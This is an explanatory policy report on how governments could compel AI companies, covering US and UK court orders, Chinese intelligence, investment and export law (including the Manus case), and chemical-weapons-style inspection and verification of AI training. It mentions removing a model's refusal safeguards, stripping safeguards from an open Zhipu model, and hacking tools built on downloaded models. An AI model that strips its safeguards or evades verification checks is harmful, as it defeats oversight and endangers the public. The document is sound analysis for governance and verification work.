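None of these cases involved AI, so how they would apply to it is an inference. The table's example is Heron, the hypothetical model that can find and exploit software flaws, assumed here to have an American maker that sells it in Britain.

| What officials want | American court order | British capability notice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A customer's conversations with Heron, on a server in Dublin | Probably available with a warrant, if the CLOUD Act covers the service | Could make the company keep the ability to decrypt them, if it counts as a telecommunications operator |
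| A copy of Heron's weights | A subpoena might reach a copy abroad, but only as evidence in an investigation or lawsuit | Probably not available, because a notice must help officials carry out surveillance warrants and similar authorisations |
| A version of Heron that will write attack code | Would stretch the All Writs Act well beyond the 1977 telephone case | Probably not available, because the safeguard does not protect anyone's communications or data |

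The CLOUD Act covers customers' data, whereas a model's weights belong to the company. But American courts have long enforced subpoenas for a company's own documents held abroad, so moving the weights to Norway would not reliably protect them from an American court order. Apple's complaint about engineering time would hardly apply, because the weights already exist. The risk of theft would be much greater than in Apple's case, though, because the weights would leave the company's control, while Pym's order allowed Apple to do the work at its own premises.

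A safeguard is closer to the iPhone's lock. How long a safeguard takes to remove depends on how the company built it. Heron's maker might be able to switch off a separate classifier for one customer in minutes, but retraining the model to undo a trained-in refusal could take weeks. It is unclear whether even the Defense Production Act could compel that retraining.

The most plausible request would be small. For example, police with a warrant for a murder suspect's encrypted laptop might ask a judge to make Heron's maker use the model to break into it, with the block on hacking switched off. The company would keep the weights and restore the block afterwards. It would struggle to argue that the order was too burdensome, so it would have to rely mainly on Apple's argument that Congress had never authorised such orders. Like Apple, it would also worry about the many requests that could follow.

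The Pentagon could not use the All Writs Act to obtain an unrestricted model for general use, because a judge can issue an order under the act only to support a case already within the court's jurisdiction, such as a search under a warrant. Britain's notices have a similar limit, although Parliament could enact a broader power.

Apple could also compromise in a way that an AI company might not be able to, by withdrawing one feature in one country without reducing protection elsewhere. The Home Office could reportedly limit its second notice to British users. An AI company could likewise change a safeguard only for British accounts, but if it handed over model weights, it could not limit them to British use, because the file would work anywhere. If American export controls covered the weights, the company would have to break one country's law or the other's unless it got a licence, and a secrecy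 rule like Britain's could stop it from telling American officials why it needed one.

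## China's hold on its AI companies

A Chinese AI company has much less chance of resisting its government than Apple had of resisting Britain's order. Apple could challenge that order before a tribunal and had the support of American officials. Chinese law gives officials broad powers to demand help, inspect AI services and stop data or technology from leaving the country, and companies seldom fight a national-security order in a Chinese court. The best-documented use of these powers against an AI company is the order that undid Meta's purchase of Manus, a Singapore-based company with Chinese founders. There is much less evidence for the most serious foreign accusation, that Chinese developers spy for the state on request.

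### The duty to help intelligence agencies

Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law, passed in 2017, obliges every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep what they learn about it secret. Under other articles, intelligence agencies can request that help, and the authorities can hold anyone who obstructs the agencies in detention for up to 15 days. Article 7 does not mention AI, require a judge's approval or limit the kinds of help. Read literally, it would let an agency ask a developer for users' conversations, a copy of a model's weights or an engineer's help.

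Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, disputed this reading in 2018, when American regulators were considering restrictions on its equipment. It submitted an opinion by a Chinese law firm, Zhong Lun, which argued that no agency could use the law to make manufacturers plant back doors. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, replied that the wording mattered little if companies could not rely on the courts to protect them from a determined government. Clarke had the better argument, but it also weakens the usual foreign case, because if Beijing's hold on companies does not depend on Article 7, the article is poor evidence of what officials ask companies to do.

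No order to an AI company under Article 7 is publicly known, but that proves little, since anyone who received one would have to keep it secret. The US government faced the same difficulty in the TikTok case. Its lawyers argued that China could compel ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, to hand over Americans' data or alter what they saw, but conceded that they had no specific intelligence showing that China had made TikTok manipulate content in the United States. In January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law requiring a sale. Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*, a Chinese disputes lawyer's analysis of the Manus case, says the Court accepted the risk to users' data as a reasonable inference.

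American politicians often go further. In a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) wrote that American companies adopt AI models whose developers increasingly "answer to Beijing". In their foreword, the chairmen cite state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. These give Beijing influence but do not show that it has ordered a developer to spy. The committees also received classified briefings, which outsiders cannot assess.

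China's enforcement of a narrower duty is better documented. Since September 2021, companies have had two days to report security flaws in their own network products to China's industry ministry. That December, Chinese newspapers reported that the ministry had suspended an information-sharing partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months. An Alibaba engineer had found a serious flaw in Log4j, widely used American-maintained software, and had told its maintainers, but the company had not promptly told the ministry. As AI models find more flaws, such reports could give the Chinese state early knowledge of many that nobody has yet fixed.

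### Registration and inspection

China's main rules on AI services are the interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and register the algorithm with the authorities. In practice, regulators treat registration as permission to launch.

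A technical document published in 2024 explains how to do the assessment. The tester puts at least 1,000 questions to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The tester also asks at least 300 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse 95% of them. The 31 listed risks include subversion, discrimination and breaches of privacy. The document advises developers, but does not require them, to watch for the model helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, so a model could pass and still be able to attack a power grid.

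Article 19 of the 2023 measures requires providers to cooperate with inspections. When officials ask, a company must explain where its training data came from, how much there was, how workers labelled it and how the algorithm works, and must give technical help. Inspectors need no warrant but must keep trade secrets confidential. Regulators can suspend a service if its provider refuses to correct a violation. On paper, this goes further than any American federal power over commercial AI. But the measures exempt organisations that develop or use AI without offering it to the mainland public, so a model built only for the Chinese army, or still in internal use, is not covered.

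Data security measures that took effect on 20 August 2026 require companies that process "important data" (broadly, data whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety) to assess their risks at least once a year and submit a report. Regulators share the reports with the state security authorities and can make spot checks, according to National Law Review's *China Newsletter* (2026). Provincial or national authorities can also order an assessment when a company's data processing appears to endanger national security.

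### Meta's purchase of Manus

Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as research with little supervision. Its founders launched it in March 2025 from a company in Beijing, which also had a subsidiary in Wuhan. The Beijing company was held through companies in Hong Kong and the Cayman Islands, a common arrangement for Chinese start-ups that want foreign investors.

In June 2025 the group decided to move its headquarters to Singapore. It then transferred its core staff and technology abroad and left the Chinese companies with minor business. On 29 December Manus announced that it was joining Meta, the American owner of Facebook. The press estimated the price at between $2 billion and $3 billion.

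China's commerce ministry said on 8 January 2026 that it would assess whether the deal complied with the rules on export controls, technology transfer, outbound investment, data transfers and cross-border mergers, but it did not announce any violation. On 27 April, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, prohibited the foreign acquisition of the "Manus project" and told the parties to undo it. The order came from the commission's office that reviews foreign investment for security risks. The decision named no company and gave no reasons, and Geopolitechs' *NDRC's Manus Decision and China's CFIUS* (2026) points out that it was a single sentence.

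The office's authority comes from the National Security Law, the Foreign Investment Law and the security review measures of 2020. Under those measures, investors in sensitive fields must notify the office before they invest, and the office can order the parties to undo a completed deal if it finds that the deal threatens national security. Article 35 of the Foreign Investment Law makes the decision final, so nobody could appeal or sue.

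The Foreign Investment Law covers investment inside China, but an American company was buying a Singaporean one. Peng, Shen and Sun (2026), in *Behind the Prohibition of Foreign Investment in the Manus Acquisition*, defended the decision on the principle of substance over form. They argue that the move to Singapore and the sale to Meta were parts of one transaction that transferred a Chinese business to foreign owners. The law also covers "indirect" investment, and the office's use of the word "project" suggests that it was considering the product and the people behind it rather than just the Singapore company.

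This is a reasonable argument for a sale six months after the move, since engineers had built the product in China. The United States made a similar claim in 2020, when it ordered ByteDance to divest TikTok's American business because of a purchase it had completed in 2017. But that business had American users and operations, while Manus had withdrawn from China by the time of the sale. The Chinese office also published no test for how long a company's Chinese origins can justify a review. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *When Chinese Tech Leaves China, Beijing Follows* warns that this broad authority and new rules on outward investment expose investments in any sector to similar reviews.

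Pressure on individuals is harder to establish. The Wall Street Journal reported in March that officials had interviewed two Manus executives and advised them not to leave China. The newspaper described this as guidance rather than a formal exit ban, and the commerce ministry said it knew nothing of the matter. Both men later appeared at a Manus launch in Singapore, according to an AFP report in Boursorama's *La start-up d'IA Manus lève plus de 500 millions de dollars* (2026).

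Meta complied, cutting off Manus employees' access to its internal data in June. In August, Manus asked some users to back up their files for the separation. Manus resumed independent operations on 1 September, according to Global Times' *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations* (2026). AFP reported that the founders and investors had bought the company back (Exame's *Sob pressão de Pequim, IA Manus se separa da Meta* (2026)). In October, Manus raised more than $500 million in a round led by the investment firms Boyu Capital and IDG Capital, and it was hiring staff to build products for the Chinese market.

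Neither Meta nor the Singapore company was based in China, but both had something to lose there. The Singapore company's founders are Chinese citizens, and Meta earned about $18 billion in 2024 from customers in China, mostly businesses advertising abroad. These ties probably explain their compliance better than the legal reasoning does.

### An American subpoena and a Chinese prohibition

Article 36 of China's Data Security Law, in force since 2021, forbids organisations and individuals in China to give data stored there to foreign courts or law-enforcement agencies without official approval. A company that breaks the rule can be fined up to 5 million yuan, roughly $700,000, and may lose its licence. The staff responsible can also be fined.

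Suppose an American grand jury suspects a developer in Hangzhou of copying an American model through distillation, and serves a subpoena at the developer's San Francisco sales office for training records stored in Hangzhou. The CLOUD Act's procedure for conflicts with foreign law would not help the company, because that procedure concerns customers' data and China has no agreement under the Act.

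The company can ask Beijing for permission, but officials may refuse or not reply. If it hands over the records anyway, it breaks Chinese law, and the police can easily reach its employees in Hangzhou. If it withholds them, an American judge may fine it daily and could collect the fines from its American assets. At the $50,000 a day that Chinese banks faced in the North Korean finance case, the American fines would exceed the maximum Chinese fine after two weeks. The American government could ask China for the records under a 2001 agreement on criminal cases, but in the banks' case American courts accepted that such requests were unlikely to work.

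A Chinese developer with few American customers could close its San Francisco office and ignore an American court's orders. The conflict between Chinese and American legal demands is worst for a company that has succeeded in both markets.

China strengthened its side of this conflict on 13 April 2026 with the *Regulations on Countering Foreign Improper Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (Xinhua, 2026, translated). They let the State Council's legal department, in practice the justice ministry, identify and announce foreign measures that it considers improper. Nobody may then carry out an announced measure or help to do so, but a Chinese company that has to comply with the foreign demand can apply for an exemption. Article 36 applies without any announcement but covers only data stored in China, while the new regulations can cover any kind of compliance.

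Reed Smith's *China issues regulations on countering foreign improper extraterritorial jurisdiction* lists fines, trade restrictions and limits on leaving or entering China among the penalties for violating a prohibition order. Chinese citizens and companies harmed by someone's compliance with a foreign measure can also sue for compensation. Foreign companies that promote or take part in an identified measure can be put on a "malicious entity list" and have their Chinese assets frozen. Under separate 2026 supply-chain regulations, producing documents for American investigations could bring countermeasures, according to Mondaq's *China Expands Its Playbook*.

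China has already used the April regulations twice, both times against the European Union. The first case involved Nuctech, which makes security scanners. In 2024 the European Commission demanded employees' emails that Nuctech stored on servers in China. Nuctech's European subsidiaries objected that Chinese law prohibited them from complying, but the president of the EU's General Court refused to suspend the demand, partly because they had not proved this. In May 2026 the Chinese justice ministry declared the Commission's investigative practices improper, so the prohibition is now explicit.

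In August it did the same for JD.com, an online retailer whose $2.5 billion bid for the German electronics chain Ceconomy the Commission was investigating. The ministry accused the Commission of demanding "extensive and unnecessary information located in China", quoted in Global Times' *China counters EU extraterritorial overreach in JD.com probe*. If a company does not cooperate, EU rules let the Commission decide the case on the facts it has, so a ban meant to protect JD.com could make it lose the deal.

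No comparable case of an AI company facing an American subpoena has become public. But on 2 May China's commerce ministry used older blocking rules to order Chinese companies not to comply with US sanctions on five refineries accused of handling Iranian oil. In October the ministry insisted that Chinese AI companies obey the laws of the countries they serve, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). A company cannot obey those laws when its own government forbids it to answer a lawful foreign demand.

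### Export controls on Chinese models

A proposal of 16 October 2026 would extend control from company sales, such as the one stopped by the Manus order, to the models themselves. The commerce and science ministries want to add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's list of prohibited and restricted exports. They invited comments until 15 November, but exporters already have to register transfers of the listed technologies beforehand. Registration does not require approval.

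A large model would need an export licence if it was trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, had at least 2 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up its weights), or ranked in the global top ten on certain public evaluations. The computing threshold matches California's. In October no released Chinese model was thought to have reached it, and the largest had used about a fifth as much computing, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). But four Chinese models had passed 2 trillion parameters. The top-ten test is vaguer, because the draft doesn't specify who does the ranking and a model could qualify on a narrow measure.

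The table follows the ministry's explanation, as set out in National Law Review's *China's Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026).

| What a Chinese developer wants to do with a restricted model | Proposed treatment |
| --- | --- |
| Let foreigners use it online | No export licence |
| Run it on its own cloud servers abroad | Licence needed, automatic if officials consider the risks controllable |
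| Give a foreign customer the weights to run | Licence needed |
| Publish the weights for the first time | Licence needed, with automatic approval promised but not yet defined |
| Export a model trained on China's "core data" | Prohibited |

Unlike Lutnick's June letter to Anthropic, the Chinese draft distinguishes use from possession. It would also cover deals like Meta's purchase of Manus, because it would treat a change in who controls Chinese technology as an export even if the company had already moved abroad.

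### Weights that anyone can download

Chinese developers publish most of the leading open models, and this limits Beijing's control as much as anyone else's. Beijing can arrest a developer's staff, take down its official download page or order it to stop releasing models, but none of this affects copies that have already been downloaded, as Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* points out. The July talks between Chinese officials and companies including Alibaba and ByteDance about limiting foreign access therefore dealt partly with future models, according to unnamed sources cited by Reuters.

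Open weights also weaken the foreign argument about Article 7. When an American bank runs a downloaded Chinese model on its own computers, the developer receives none of the bank's data, so it has none to hand to an intelligence agency. If the bank used the developer's online service, the developer would receive its data. A downloaded model could still contain harmful behaviour that its developer trained into it, and the House committees warned that ordinary evaluations may miss this. The bank can reduce that risk by testing the model and limiting what it can access.

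Foreign governments have no more control over downloaded copies than Beijing does. In October 2026 Washington ordered its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI products, but developers can adapt and rename a downloaded model and build it into other software without disclosing its origin. The House committees also reported that anyone could remove the safeguards from a leading open model by Zhipu, another Chinese developer, for a few thousand dollars of computing. An attacker who breached several South Korean banks that autumn reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. DeepSeek could have closed the attacker's account if the tool used its online service, but if the tool used a downloaded copy, neither Beijing nor Seoul could have switched it off without finding the machine it was running on.

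Beijing has not decided how far to restrict open releases. In a July speech, President Xi Jinping called for both more openness and "security and controllability". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that the 2023 measures also commit the state to both development and security. The October draft exempts technology that is already public, but not technology released for the first time. As ChinaTalk points out, this gives developers a reason to publish their largest models before the rules become final. Beijing could then restrict only later models.

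## How private chemical plants are inspected

A government that suspects a foreign AI company of military work can seldom inspect it. Governments have partly solved this problem for chemicals, which also have both civilian and military uses. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, international inspectors visit private factories that make products such as dyes, medicines and plastics to check that the factories are not making weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) runs the inspections for the convention's 193 member countries. This is the most developed system for checking private companies for military work, which makes it an obvious model for an agreement on AI.

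### Which plants have to declare themselves

The Convention bans the use of any toxic chemical to kill or harm people, whether or not the chemical appears on a list. But the OPCW uses three lists, called schedules, to decide which factories to inspect. The schedules group chemicals by how useful they are for weapons and for ordinary industry. Plants that make large amounts of other organic chemicals must also declare themselves, because their equipment might be able to make weapons materials. The threshold is normally 200 tonnes a year, or 30 tonnes for a chemical containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine.

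Companies report to their own government, which passes the figures to the OPCW. About 350 organisations a year report in Britain, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. In the United States, BIS, the bureau behind the June 2026 letter to Anthropic, does most of this work. At the end of 2024, the OPCW (2025) knew of 5,502 declarable sites in 80 countries, of which 5,072 were open to inspection. The table combines that count with the 2025 inspections reported in the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026).

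| Type of site | Chemicals it handles | Sites open to inspection | Inspections in 2025 | Average gap between visits at that rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Schedule 1 | Weapons such as sarin, with little or no peaceful use | 28 | 11 | 2.5 years |
| Schedule 2 | Possible weapons ingredients with some legitimate uses, such as one used in ink | 229 | 49 | 5 years |
| Schedule 3 | Possible weapons ingredients that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene, for plastics | 374 | 10 | 37 years |
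| Other plants | Other organic chemicals | 4,441 | 130 | 34 years |

Before the pandemic, the OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections a year, but it carried out only 80 in 2021. It plans 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027, but its director-general warned in March that security problems, travel costs and restrictions in some countries might prevent it from meeting the 2026 target. The OPCW is also short of money. Governments paid their contributions so late in 2025 that it had used up its reserve fund by October, according to its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025).

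### A visit to an ordinary plant

If a company in Ohio makes 5,000 tonnes a year of an unlisted chemical for paint, the OPCW's software may pick its plant for inspection. The choice is random, with some weight for geographical balance and for what the OPCW knows about each site. The OPCW must notify Washington at least 120 hours before its inspectors reach the plant, compared with 48 hours for a Schedule 2 site. Under the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse* title, American officials must then give the company a written notice naming the inspectors within six hours, or as soon as possible after that. An FBI agent must accompany the team. Employees of the federal environmental and workplace-safety agencies may not, so the company need not fear that an arms inspection will lead to a fine for an environmental or safety violation.

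The visit begins with a briefing of up to three hours on the plant's layout, activities and safety rules. The inspectors then walk round, compare the equipment and records with the declaration, and ask questions, such as why a paint plant needs reactors that resist unusually corrosive chemicals. They have 24 hours at an ordinary plant and 96 at a Schedule 2 site, unless both sides agree to more.

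Within a day of finishing an inspection, the inspectors give the host government their preliminary findings in writing. The UK government (2016) includes a template of this document in its guide for companies, so plant managers can see beforehand what the inspectors will record. The final report goes to the OPCW's director-general within 30 days, with any comments from the host government.

Inspections usually find nothing serious. None of the 200 inspections in 2024 left the OPCW uncertain whether a site was complying. Eleven raised issues that needed further attention, and in 108 the inspectors recommended adding information to the declarations. Three took place at plants that did not qualify for inspection, because of errors in the declarations. This record could mean that the industry almost never makes weapons, or that inspectors would seldom notice if it did, since they visit only sites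 that governments have declared.

### Keeping trade secrets from the inspectors

Chemical companies worry mainly that inspectors will learn their recipes. The Chemical Weapons Convention therefore allows managed access, which means the host can hide anything inspectors do not need to see to answer the question they came to ask. The fullest rules are in the treaty text in *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, and hosts use similar methods in routine visits. They can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers, or let inspectors choose a few rooms at random instead of seeing them all.

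Chemical analysis could reveal far more about a plant than a walk round it, so inspectors can run their instruments in a "blinded" mode. The software then compares a sample with a database of chemicals relevant to the Convention and reports only the matches. It would not report the Ohio company's paint ingredient. This lets inspectors check for nerve agents without learning what other chemicals the plant holds. They rarely need this mode, as only six inspections in 2024 involved sampling.

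If a secret leaks, an American company can sue its own government. The *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* makes the government liable for harm done by the OPCW's staff as well as by American officials. This is sensible, because the company could hardly collect from an international organisation.

Much of this would work for AI, but the permission to log off computers would not. The secrets on a chemical plant's computers are incidental to the inspection, whereas almost everything an inspector would want to check at an AI company is on a computer.

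### Foreign inspectors and the American Constitution

The 1998 act also had to reconcile foreign inspections with the Fourth Amendment. Officials must first ask the company for consent, which the U.S. Code lets it refuse "for any reason or no reason". If it refuses, they need an administrative warrant, which requires a neutral plan for selecting sites but no suspicion of wrongdoing. A judge must issue the warrant promptly if the government shows that the plant is subject to routine inspection, that the OPCW followed the treaty's selection procedures and that the visit will stay within certain limits. Each Schedule 2, Schedule 3 or ordinary plant site can receive only one routine inspection a year, and Schedule 3 and ordinary plants nationwide can receive no more than 20 a year combined. Wilfully blocking an authorised inspection is illegal.

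Random selection makes the warrant easy to justify because officials can't single out a company they dislike. Congress also protected the right to refuse consent by forbidding the government to require a waiver of constitutional rights as a condition of a contract. Defence contractors accept American security reviews as a condition of their clearance, but they can still insist on a warrant for an OPCW inspection.

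Congress restricted inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Unless the Convention requires otherwise, inspectors may not examine a company's financial, pricing, personnel or research data. No sample may leave the United States for analysis, so foreign laboratories cannot check a disputed result. The president can refuse any inspection that he thinks may threaten national security. The Convention lets a government shield secrets unrelated to chemical weapons but not turn inspectors away altogether, so a president who used this power would probably breach the treaty.

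An AI inspection law modelled on the 1998 act would have a good chance of surviving a Fourth Amendment challenge. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, officials could inspect them on a fixed schedule instead of choosing them at random. But the act's exceptions would weaken inspections more in AI than in chemistry. Training methods and test results are research data, and the developers that most interest a foreign government are often military suppliers, which a president would be tempted to exempt.

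### The inspection nobody has requested

Routine visits cannot find a secret factory, so the Convention also lets any member demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of any place in another member's territory. The accused government has no right to refuse, and only the OPCW's Executive Council can block the request, by a three-quarters majority (31 of its 41 members). In the United States, if a company does not consent to a challenge inspection, officials need a criminal search warrant based on probable cause. The treaty allows for this because it requires a government to give only the greatest access that its constitutional limits on searches permit.

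No government has requested a challenge inspection in nearly three decades, according to the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025). The United States repeatedly accused Iran of breaking the treaty, and Cuba accused the United States over its base at Guantánamo Bay, but neither asked for an inspection. The law journal article *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested one in April 2018 instead of bombing Syria after a reported chemical attack at Douma.

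The main deterrent to requesting an inspection is probably the risk of finding nothing. The accused government can keep inspectors out of the site for up to 108 hours after they enter the country. If they then find nothing, the accuser looks foolish and the accused government is cleared, perhaps wrongly. The accuser may also have to reveal how it learned about the site, and the accused government can retaliate by requesting an inspection of its own.

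Governments prefer gentler procedures. Under the treaty text on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, any member can ask the Executive Council to obtain an explanation, and can request a special session of all members if it still has doubts after 60 days. In 2025 Benin, Chad and Mauritania asked the Council to obtain an explanation over allegations that chemical weapons had been used in Sudan. In November 2026 Britain called on Sudan to finish its own investigation (Department for Energy Security & Net Zero, *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*). The OPCW's staff cannot start an investigation there on their own initiative.

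Syria shows the risk of relying on declarations. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and by January 2016 the OPCW had verified the destruction of everything Syria had declared, but the declaration was false. After President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, the new government let inspectors in, and the OPCW now thinks more than 100 places may have been involved in the weapons programme. Even a cooperative government can lose evidence. When inspectors went to a base near Aleppo in January 2026 to examine 75 undeclared cylinders, officials told them the cylinders had gone to a scrapyard a month earlier.

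Chemical weapons leave residues that laboratories can sometimes detect years later, but an AI company could delete a model's weights or send them abroad long before the 108 hours ran out.

### What inspectors could check in a data centre

An agreement on AI would probably have to start with computing chips, because the largest models need thousands of them and inspectors can count them. The chips also use a lot of electricity, which makes a big data centre harder to hide than a laboratory. A company could declare its chips and the work it did on them, much as the Ohio company declares its tonnes of chemicals.

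The main difficulty is checking a company's declaration without learning its secrets. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) sets out six largely independent layers of checks. One uses security features inside AI chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three depend on people, such as whistleblowers. Because the layers are largely independent, a state that tampered with the chips would still have to fool the monitoring devices and keep its engineers quiet.

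| Technique | What inspectors could learn without seeing the weights | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensors that measure, for example, power use | Roughly how much work the chips did | A reliable way to tell training from other heavy computing |
| Taps on the cables between chips | Whether traffic fits the declared work, since training a large model needs constant communication | Devices that are fast enough and that both sides trust |
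| Certificates signed by the chip | Which program ran | Chips that withstand tampering by an owner who has them in his building |
| Re-running samples of the work | Whether the declared code and data produce the recorded results | Exact repeatability, and a sealed computer that both sides trust |
| Whistleblower programmes | Whether there are undeclared sites or false records | Safety for people who speak out in countries that punish them |

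Re-running samples of a model's training is the closest equivalent of the blinded chemical test. During training, a tap records the traffic between chips. The company keeps the encrypted record and gives inspectors a short digital fingerprint of it, so that it cannot later alter the record undetected. The inspectors then choose moments at random. A sealed computer at the company's site uses the model's weights to repeat the computation from those moments, and the inspectors see only whether the results match.

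Inspectors need few samples. The hypothetical run from the discussion of reporting rules uses 50,000 chips for 64 days, which comes to about 4.6 million pieces of work if each piece is one minute on 1,000 chips. Suppose the company secretly spent 1% of those pieces training a different model. If inspectors re-ran 300 random pieces, they would repeat less than a hundredth of 1% of the work and have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of missing every false piece. This assumes that a false piece always fails the test and that the company has declared all its chips.

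The first assumption is not yet safe, because running the same program twice on AI chips can give slightly different numbers. Thousands of small additions finish in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. Inspectors would have to accept near matches, which would leave some room for cheating. They would also need a way to check claims that some chips were doing other work, such as weather forecasting.

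In 2007, British and Norwegian scientists began working on how to trust a sealed computer used to inspect nuclear warheads. The inspector wants proof that an object is a real warhead, but the owner must not reveal its design. A machine supplied by the owner might be rigged to report a match, while one supplied by the inspectors might be built to leak the design. Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI, but that many of the tools have yet to be built or tested against a determined opponent.

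These techniques show what a company did with its chips but reveal little about what the finished model can do. Inspectors could ask the model test questions on a sealed machine, but they would have to agree beforehand on the questions and on what counts as a dangerous answer. Government evaluators inside AI companies, as in the SAFE AI Act, would be better at assessing the model's abilities, but few governments would let a rival's evaluators stay.

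### Where chemistry is a poor guide

Chemical inspectors can compare what goes into a plant with what comes out, since a tonne of product needs a corresponding amount of raw material. They could not track copies of an AI model this way, because copying uses up no material. A model with two trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up two terabytes, which fit on a drive the size of a pocket notebook. An inspection can establish how a company trained a model, but it cannot show that no copy has left the building. A treaty could therefore limit large training runs, and perhaps large-scale use, with some confidence, but not possession of a model.

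Setting thresholds is a second difficulty. The schedules name particular chemicals, and the amounts that trigger a declaration are measured in tonnes. For AI, the European Union, California and China's draft export rules have no common threshold, and any number they agreed on would soon be out of date. The chemical lists change slowly. Members first amended them in November 2019, 20 months after Russian agents used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England, and the change took effect in June 2020. An AI treaty would need a technical body that could revise its limits without waiting for every member to agree.

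A visit every 34 years would also be useless for an industry that releases new models every few months. A better precedent is the OPCW's monitoring of the plants where governments destroyed their declared chemical weapons. Inspectors stayed on site while those plants were operating, and the United States destroyed the last declared stockpile in 2023. Perhaps a few dozen data centres are large enough to matter, so keeping inspectors at them permanently would be affordable.

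The hardest difference to overcome is political. Chemical inspectors enforce a ban that nearly every government accepts, on weapons that private companies had little wish to sell. No comparable ban exists for AI, which armed forces are eager to buy. An AI treaty would need a narrower aim that rival states might both want, such as testing the largest models before release to see whether they could help someone make biological weapons.

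The Chemical Weapons Convention bars members from trading Schedule 1 or Schedule 2 chemicals with countries outside the treaty, which gave the American chemical industry a commercial reason to support joining in 1997. Governments could create a similar incentive with advanced AI chips, because a few companies in the United States and allied countries make most of the best ones and could sell only to countries that accept inspection. The incentive will weaken as China makes more of its own chips.
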